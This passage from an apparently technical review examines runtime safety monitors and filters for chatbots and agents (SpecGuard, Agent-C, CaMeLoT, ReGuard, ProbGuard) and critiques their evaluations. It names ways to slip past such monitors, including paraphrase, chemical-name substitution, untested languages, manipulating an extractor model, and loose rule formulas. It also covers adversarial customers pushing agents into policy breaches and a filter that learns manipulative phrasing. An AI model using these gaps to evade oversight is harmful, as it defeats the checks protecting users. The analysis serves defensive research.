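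The comparison is also unfair to the guard models. Each guard saw one exchange at a time and raised an alarm if it flagged any exchange, whereas SpecGuard kept a memory across exchanges. Other guards have done much better when they read the full transcript, but Li and colleagues didn't test their four guard models that way. SafeDream, which follows the conversation, reached an F1 of about 0.90 on both collections in its developers' tests, though the test conditions may have differed from those of Li and colleagues.

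Some of the comparison figures are also inconsistent. WildGuard, one of the four guards, caught 53.9 per cent of the attacks in SafeMTData and flagged 2.2 per cent of the other conversations. Any score that gives these rates at some threshold must have an AUROC of at least 0.539 × 0.978, or about 0.53, but the paper lists 0.444. The AUROC must therefore come from a different score than the one used to flag conversations, so the F1 scores are the safer basis for comparison.

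SpecGuard's verdict matched the label in about 98 per cent of conversations in the Chinese set, whereas human experts agreed with SafeDialBench's judge model just over 80 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues developed their matchers on other collections and froze them before the test, so they didn't simply fit them to the test labels. Still, such a close match suggests that the word patterns may rely on regularities in the wording of the benchmark's attacks that real users might not share.

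SpecGuard's 90.7 per cent alarm rate on the SafeMTData attacks is odd for another reason. SafeMTData labels a conversation as an attack even if the assistant refuses in the end, but SpecGuard can raise an alarm only if it finds substantive help. Either the recorded assistants gave harmful help at some point in nearly all of these conversations, or the matchers count some harmless replies as help.

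More than half of the test conversations contained a violation, a far higher share than in normal traffic. If only one conversation in a thousand contained a violation, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct at the error rates from the English set, and about 1 in 30 at those from the Chinese set. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for everyday conversations than for these benchmarks, but it would have to be much lower before a reviewer could trust a typical alarm.

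### Where the proofs begin

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton reports a violation exactly when the sequence of propositions matches its rule. They also prove that live monitoring and a later audit reach the same verdict on the same conversation, and that nothing said afterwards can cancel a violation. In a test on 5,000 randomly generated sequences, their checker replayed all 1,652 rule matches. But the proofs don't cover the step from text to propositions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the evaluation gives no error rate for any single proposition.

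Small error rates add up. If a program judged each of the 15 propositions correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get every proposition right in 93 per cent of turns and 69 per cent of five-turn conversations. Many of these errors wouldn't change the verdict, because a rule depends on only a few propositions.

A false alarm usually requires several conditions to appear true at once, which helps keep false alarms rare, but a single misjudged proposition is enough to make a rule miss a violation. Rule 1 depends on five propositions, so if the program judged each correctly 95 per cent of the time, the rule would catch only 77 per cent of the violations it describes (0.95⁵), although another rule might catch some of the rest. All ten rules also require that the reply has substantive content and isn't an effective refusal, so if the program mistakes a harmful answer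 for a refusal, no rule can flag that turn.

SpecGuard treats any fact that its matchers don't find as false, and it classifies a conversation with no detected facts as safe. A control engineer's filter with poor sensors would instead be designed for the worst case. The matchers cover only Chinese and English, so they would probably find no propositions in a Welsh conversation, and SpecGuard would let it through. A more cautious design could give each proposition a third value, "unknown", and treat it as true or false, whichever is worse. That would restore the usual guarantee, but also block many harmless replies.

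The obvious way to exploit this is rewording. Li and colleagues warn that propositions based on surface cues become unstable under paraphrase, and they assume an attacker who adapts to the conversation. But they report no tests with paraphrased conversations or with an attacker who tries to evade the matchers. Having the model replace chemical names with harmless words, as Anthropic's testers did, would probably work here too, because the matchers look for words from a harmful subject area near instructions.

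A language model could extract the propositions instead. It would cope better with unusual wording, and the rules and automata could stay as they are. But its answers would again be classifications with an unknown error rate, and an attacker could try to manipulate it like any other guard model. Unlike a single risk score, the automata would still show which judgement led to an alarm.

### Rules that look back and rules that count

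TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*, 2026) is based on the same principle. According to *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), it translates messages into atomic propositions and checks the resulting sequence against rules in *past-time* temporal logic, which refers only to the current and earlier turns.

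This form suits a monitor well, because the monitor never has to wait for the future to reach a verdict. Rule A becomes "whenever the assistant discloses account details, verification has succeeded at least once". To evaluate the last part, the monitor updates one bit per turn:

once(p) at turn t = p at turn t, or once(p) at turn t − 1

Each further operator in a rule costs one more bit of this kind, however long the conversation becomes.

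A rule with counts needs more memory. A bank might lock out a caller after three wrong codes, and an automaton with four states, for zero, one, two and three wrong codes, can enforce that. Now suppose the bank allows at most three wrong codes in a customer's last 20 attempts. The automaton has to remember where in the window each wrong code lies, because old ones drop out at different times. A straightforward version has one safe state for each possible arrangement:

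1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351

This is still finite, but tedious to write by hand. A rule such as "at no point may more than half of the replies so far have flattered the user" has no finite version, because the difference between the number of flattering and non-flattering replies can grow without limit.

Kekatos and colleagues point out that past-time logic with yes-or-no propositions cannot add up numbers. They recommend a finite encoding where one exists, and otherwise a richer logic or a monitoring language that supports arithmetic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites work on two logics that combine rules about time with arithmetic. These logics would let a designer state a limit on, say, the share of replies that encourage emotional reliance on a chatbot. The limit would still have to be chosen, and someone or something would have to decide which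 replies count as encouraging reliance.

### Facts from tool calls

Deciding whether a message pursues a harmful objective requires interpretation, but whether an agent has called the refund tool, and for what amount, can be checked in the record. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sequence of an agent's actions for this reason, since checks that match text are fragile when a language model keeps varying its wording.

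The fullest test of this approach is Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built for agents that serve customers. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact an online shop or an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm who the customer is before it does anything else. For one of the shop's tools, the corresponding rule says that before the agent fetches the details of an order, it must already have looked up a user by email address, and that

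- the lookup succeeded,
- the user it found owns the order, and
- the order exists.

The last two conditions are *state checks*. The system evaluates them by querying the shop's database, so it doesn't have to infer anything from the conversation.

While the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. It then checks whether the call complies by using a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the call doesn't comply, Agent-C discards it and has the model write another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name and continue from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities needed for this, so Agent-C must request the whole call again. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message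 that lists the possible reasons.

Kamath and colleagues compared it with two other safeguards. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge whether the agent follows a written policy, and AgentSpec checks actions against rules but can't refer to the shop's records. The first column below gives the average share of cases in which open-weight models complied with the policy. The second gives the share of shop tasks that one of these models, Qwen3-32B, completed without breaking the policy.

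| Safeguard | Compliance, open-weight models | Shop tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Stronger models gained less because they broke fewer rules to begin with. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its share of tasks completed rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. When simulated customers tried to make the agent break the shop's policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful more than 20 per cent of the time without a safeguard, and never with Agent-C.

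The 100 per cent compliance is not very surprising, because a system that refuses every call that breaks a rule will always comply with that rule, as long as the software works. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative. Part of that gain comes from counting a task completed in breach of the policy as a failure. But AgentSpec and DynaGuard had the same advantage over the unprotected agent, and both did worse than Agent-C. Blocking a bad call and letting the model try again seems to be a good way to get a task finished.

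In one test case, a customer returns an order and wants the refund sent to her PayPal account, although she paid by credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its system prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, it declined and passed the case to a human.

### The formula and the sentence

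A rule on tool calls can be exact and still misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. Agent-C's formula for refunds accepts a payment method if the database confirms that it is the original one, or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation of the policy, but the policy requires an *existing* gift card. The formula would allow a refund to an invented card, or to somebody else's, unless the refund tool itself rejected it. The formula they print for fetching order details is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the formula recognises only email, so it would turn away some honest customers.

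Kekatos and colleagues describe the general problem. A solver's guarantee applies to the formula, not to the sentence it was translated from, so a bad translation produces a "confidently wrong certificate", which people may trust more than an ordinary guess. The risk grows when software does the translating. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can write Agent-C's rules from ordinary sentences, and ShieldAgent, which Li and colleagues mention among earlier work, extracts its rules from policy documents. But a person can read a three-line formula and notice that it doesn't cover who owns the gift card, whereas nobody can inspect a boundary among 4,096 activations that way.

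### When stopping breaks a rule

All of SpecGuard's rules forbid something, so a refusal can't break them. Agent-C also allows rules that require something, for example that an agent which opens a file must close it later. An agent that stops after opening the file breaks this rule, so refusing is no longer a safe fallback. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C detects the unmet requirement and ends the session with an error. By then it may be too late, as with the agent that has deleted the original files but not yet written the copies.

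*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such obligations before the agent acts. It works with agents that first write their whole plan as a short program. It converts the program into a finite model, and a *model checker* examines every path through it. One rule, for an agent that handles security alerts, requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate an incident after opening a ticket for it. If some path does neither, the model checker returns that path, and the language model can try to repair the plan. The finite model allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans, but it won't miss a violation because a loop ran longer than expected.

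Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and built one unsafe plan for each. The model checker caught all seven, whereas a simplified version of an earlier system, which judges each call separately as the agent makes it, caught one. They chose most of the rules because the earlier system can't express them, so the test shows which rules the logic can express, not how often agents go wrong. The approach does look ahead, because the plan lays out every step in advance. An open conversation has no such plan, because nobody knows what the user will write next.

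Exact propositions also depend on someone recording the facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The recordings mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so there was little data for checking rules about the order of events. The rules were reduced to lists of risky actions, and simple keyword rules would have reached the same verdicts. Operators who want rules such as "no payment without approval" need systems that log each approval.

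In the bank example, tool calls make Rule A exact. The rule forbids the call that fetches the balance until the bank's system confirms the code, which happens in turn 3. The monitor doesn't have to recognise a disclosure in unusual wording, because the assistant can't reveal a balance it hasn't received, provided that nobody put the customer's records into its prompt beforehand. Rule B needs only one more proposition, "the caller has shown that they aren't Maria", and forbids transfers once it is true. Rule B is just as exact, but a program has to extract the proposition from the remark about the hospital and the phone. SpecGuard's matchers would probably find nothing in turn 5, because the caller doesn't state a harmful objective. A language model might notice the remark, but it might also misread an honest customer who is about to go into hospital herself, and the rule would then block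 her transfers for the rest of the call.

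## Simulator studies: safe sets defined by outcomes

An exact rule about tool calls limits what an assistant does, but the bank mainly cares about what happens to Maria's money. Some researchers therefore define failure as an outcome in the world, such as a crash or an overspent budget, and use a simulator to learn which situations lead to it. They treat the text of a conversation only as evidence about the world.

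### Failures outside the text

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed this for dialogue in 2024. They separate a person's values, which an AI system should serve as well as it can, from a person's needs, which it must never violate. Their failure set contains the situations that violate a critical need, such as injury or financial ruin. Since a chatbot often can't observe these situations directly, the filter relies on the inferred failure set, and designers need a way to tell which of the chatbot's internal states belong to it.

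The proposal lists four sources for this. Designers can write general rules, and users can state their needs, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction. A system might also infer a person's needs from their behaviour, or draw on the common sense that language models have learned. As an example of the last source, Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot tells a user whose parents are out how to make popcorn in a microwave. They asked whether the user might have come to harm, and GPT-4 answered that this was possible, partly because the bowl might not be microwave-safe. The answer is sensible, but a cautious model could say the same of most conversations about cooking. If the failure set included every state in which harm is merely possible, a filter would permit very little.

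Their kitchen example also shows how much a safe set depends on assumptions about the user. After telling the child to take a bowl, the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of before it mentions the microwave. This state is in the safe set if the child always waits for the next message, but not if the child might switch on the microwave without waiting.

Bajcsy and Fisac leave this assumption to the designer, who could, for example, exclude actions that people know will cause harm. They prove that, under such an assumption, Hsu and colleagues' guarantee also holds for the inferred failure set. They didn't build such a filter, and they expect learned versions to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

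### A bag of sweets

The method for learning such a filter came from robotics. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A soft bag's behavior is very hard to describe with equations, but anyone can see in a photograph whether Skittles have spilled.

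Their filter uses three learned components. A *world model* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how each movement would change it. A classifier, trained on labelled images, marks the latent states that show a failure. A third network learns the safety value function from the world model's predictions, averaging over them instead of taking the worst case. This network trains on predicted states, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets during this step.

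In a simulated test with toy blocks, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over. Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car whose safe set they could calculate exactly. The filter given only images and the car's heading kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter given its exact position. For a real robot that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, but the robot still spilled something in about a quarter of its runs.

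The filter's assurance is limited to what the training data covers. When the world model's training data showed the car driving straight and turning left but never right, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could save the car. For the task with the bag, the data included 150 demonstrations in which the robot spilled the sweets. The equivalent for a chatbot would be recordings of conversations that ended in harm.

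### A filter that learns from consequences

Pandya and colleagues applied this method to agents that read and write text. Their filter, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Its latent state z encodes recent observations and actions, and a function D translates z into a state of the world. The *latent safe set* contains every z from which some way of acting keeps D(z) outside the failure set forever.

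In a conversation, one latent state may fit several states of the world. Pandya and colleagues mention a cautious version of the definition that requires all of those world states to be safe, but for simplicity they treat D(z) as a single estimate. Their equation also averages over what might happen next, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac assume the worst allowable human behaviour.

The *failure margin* measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total price of the items in the cart. In the experiment, the agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart can start above the budget, so the test uses only the final total.

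This safe set can be worked out by hand. Suppose the cart contains items at $30, $25, $20, $10 and $5, and the agent has two removals left. If it removes the two most expensive items, the total is $35, with a margin of $15. If it removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55, a margin of −$5. Removing the $5 item therefore lowers the total but takes the cart out of the safe set. The number of removals left matters here in the same way as the distance left for braking.

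ReGuard has to learn such sets by trial and error. For each action a in state z, it estimates the lowest margin that will follow if it acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min { ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ is the state of the world after the action, ℓ(s′) is its margin, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose an action leaves a car 3 metres clear of an obstacle, but even the best steering from there ends 1 metre inside it. Then Q is 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, so the action is unsafe even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The maximum lets ReGuard learn whether any later action could still prevent the failure. BRT-Align, the look-ahead method for internal activations, uses a similar rule without the maximum, so it learns how a reply will turn out if nobody intervenes.

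The filter also uses these estimates to choose a fallback. If Q is positive for the action an agent proposes, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. When the action is a sentence, ReGuard scores each possible next token and combines its scores with those of the original language model, because training for safety alone tends to produce gibberish.

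### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two round obstacles. Every half-second, the model reads a description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car can't stop, so the model can't avoid a crash by refusing to act. The table shows the results when each system did all the steering.

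| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small model rewarded for matching that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model rewarded by a judge model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two small models differed only in their reward. One learned from a filter that got the consequences right, and the other from a judge model that read the description and decided whether a steering choice was safe. The model trained with the judge did much worse, which is good evidence for learning from outcomes when a judge can't predict them. But this judge had to work out distances and angles from text, and a judge model may well be better at predicting the effects of an insult. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for the task,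 and stronger models have since replaced both.

ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback failed, which is a serious weakness. Hsu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. The learned safe set closely matched that of the filter with exact positions (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but ReGuard's fallback steers less well than the ideal one, so it can't rescue the car from every state in that set. A margin for error would help. On the real robot, for example, Nakamura and colleagues' filter intervened as soon as the value fell to 0.3, rather than at zero.

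Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to filter the actions of other models that were steering the car. They compared it with a driving version of the guard model Llama Guard, which flagged an action only if the car's next position would be a failure, and then ended the run. This guard had the lowest failure rate because a run that ended just before a crash didn't count as a crash, although a real car would have gone on to hit the obstacle. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models.

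Adding a good steering policy to this guard didn't help much either, because the guard's alarms came too late. At the scale in the prompts, the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres and the car's turning circle has a radius of 12 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start turning at least 8.4 metres from its edge, but the guard checked only one step ahead, which is 5 metres. Checking one step ahead would be enough for a chatbot whose refusals are harmless.

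The shopping results are less informative. ReGuard kept the total within the budget for seven of eight starting carts. The same small model without the training did so for five, and GPT-4o did so for seven with no special training. A difference of two carts could easily be chance, and an ordinary program could find the best removals by sorting the items by price.

The third test comes closest to a conversation. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, a Llama-3.1-8B model instructed to steer the car. In one version, the driver followed only advice that sounded very urgent and otherwise did something different from what the adviser suggested. This driver reached the goal in 42.9 per cent of runs with advice from the untrained small model and in 53.3 per cent with advice from ReGuard. A driver without this behaviour reached the goal in 82.4 and 84.9 per cent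 of runs, respectively.

Both advisers' prompts included the correct steering choice and a description of how the driver would react. The test therefore measured how persuasively they could phrase the advice, not whether they could recognise danger. In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters.

That worked on this driver, but the failure margin measures only collisions, so a false alarm would score as highly as an honest warning if both kept the car on the track. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that people could misuse systems with this kind of foresight to manipulate users. A designer who wants honest advice has to include dishonesty in the failure set, which again requires someone or something to judge the text.

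ReGuard also needs new training for every new rule. Training it on a single track with two fixed obstacles took 66 hours on one graphics processor. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single robot filter whose safety rule is given as a sentence. The filter reduced violations and worked partly on rules it wasn't trained on. A filter like this could let different organisations state their own rules for conversations, though the rules in these experiments concerned what a robot arm does to objects.

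### Learning an agent's habits

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) combines outcomes with the logical propositions used in the monitoring studies. Experts choose yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones.

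The program then records the agent at work and counts how often each transition between states occurs. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The monitor uses this chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold θ.

Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. In the next step, it finishes cooking safely with probability 0.7 or leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away too long. If k is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, then

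k = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 × k

so k is about 0.85, and the probability from outside the kitchen is 0.6k, or about 0.51. With θ = 0.7, the alarm sounds when the robot leaves. With θ = 0.9, it sounds as soon as the stove is on.

These probabilities describe how the agent usually behaves, whereas the safety value function describes the best it could do. The robot outside the kitchen could turn round, so that state is in the largest safe set even though the agent fails from there almost half the time. Because the chain models usual behaviour, it is useful for predicting what an unreliable agent will do, but it may become wrong if the developer updates the underlying model.

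Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. After an alarm, the monitor either stopped the agent or let it continue with a warning added to its prompt.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
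| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented 94 per cent of the unsafe runs but also 82 per cent of the completed tasks. Without a monitor, every run was either unsafe or completed, so we can treat the four thresholds as points on a single ROC curve, with an AUROC of roughly 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, so the low unsafe rate comes mostly from stopping nearly every run. Warning the agent gave a much better balance between safety and task completion, as Agent-C's second attempts did for customer service.

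The researchers also tested the method on Apollo, driving software that doesn't use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule, the monitor always raised an alarm beforehand. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds early, but three of the seven came less than a second early. At θ = 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of safe drives. At θ = 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds early, but the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

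### How much data a learned state needs

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. An event that occurs in one run in twenty has a 21 per cent chance of never appearing in 30 runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would need between 185 and 1,016 recordings for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. Even then, the guarantee assumes that the experts' states contain everything that affects the next step, which is the transition condition for a sound abstraction, and more recordings can't make up for a proposition the experts left out.

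Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, derive the states from recorded histories instead of asking experts for them. Their program first treats every recorded history as a separate state. It then merges histories if their recorded continuations don't conflict and they share a long enough continuation. It builds a shield from the resulting finite model in the usual way and updates the shield as more data arrive.

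They prove that the shield enforces its safety rule if the learned model *abstracts* the real system, meaning that the model allows every sequence of actions that is possible in reality and predicts the right output for it. The merging program is certain to find such a model if its data include a *characteristic set*. Roughly, this is a collection of sequences that reaches every state, tries every possible action there and shows how any two states differ in what follows. For a dialogue model with 24 states, 20 kinds of user message and 10 kinds of reply, the data would have to cover up to 4,800 transitions, plus whatever else is needed to tell the states apart.

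The shield limits these data, because nobody sees what would follow an action it blocks. Waga and colleagues therefore claim safety only in the limit, provided the learner eventually tries every permitted action and each episode is long enough to reach every state. Until then, their shield treats unfamiliar actions as safe, because the learner could not explore otherwise. On a small grid where a robot had to avoid walls and a second robot, training with the shield still included an average of 5,623 episodes with undesired behaviour, compared with 6,996 without it. That many failures are acceptable in a simulator, but would not be in conversations with real people seeking advice.

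The theorem also assumes that the same sequence of actions always produces the same output. Conversations violate this assumption if failure depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the caller is really Maria. The same history can then count as a failure in one case and not in another, and no way of merging histories can separate the two cases.

### From budgets to advice

The bank assistant suits outcome-based filters well, because customers report fraud and the bank records the losses. Rule A needs no simulator, since the bank's system already records whether verification succeeded. For Rule B, the bank could simulate honest callers and impostors, and set the failure margin at 5 euros minus the money lost. If a fraction p of the simulated callers with a given history are impostors, transferring 2,310 euros has an average margin of 5 − 2,310p, which is negative if more than about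 1 in 460 are impostors. The remark about Maria's phone in turn 5 would probably push p above that, but only if the bank had included simulated impostors who make such remarks. The cautious version of the latent safe set would even forbid the assistant to read out any balance, because some caller with the same history might be an impostor. Learning from outcomes could also produce a better fallback than refusal, such as holding the transfer for a day and contacting Maria by another route.

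A simulator can register a crash or an overspent budget exactly, but for most advice it has no comparable measure of harm. Bad relationship advice and persuasion that leaves someone with a false belief are two examples. A designer could have one language model play the user and another rate how much harm the user suffered, but the failure set would then again consist of whatever text the second model labels unsafe. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building simulators with reliable safety outcomes remains an open challenge for many kinds of agent. They also didn't compare their simulated driver with human drivers, so even the persuasion results may not carry over to people.

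There is still a strong case for looking ahead in sensitive conversations. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* argues that harm in these conversations often develops gradually, through replies that are each acceptable on their own. In its example, a user tells a mental-health chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the chatbot suggests getting some rest and talking about it tomorrow. The reply is polite and doesn't mention self-harm, so a filter that checks only that reply might pass it. The paper proposes simulating a few more turns before sending such a reply, and rejecting it if it could make a later violation unavoidable.

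This extends the paper's framework, which checks each proposed reply against rules about things such as tone and empathy and offers no formal guarantee. The simulated turns would have to show how a suicidal person might respond to being told to rest. A language model can produce plausible responses, but the filter also needs the dangerous ones, including silence. Simulated turns could still help the chatbot choose a more careful reply or bring in a human sooner, but they can't establish that a conversation is inside a safe set until someone has compared the simulated users with real ones.
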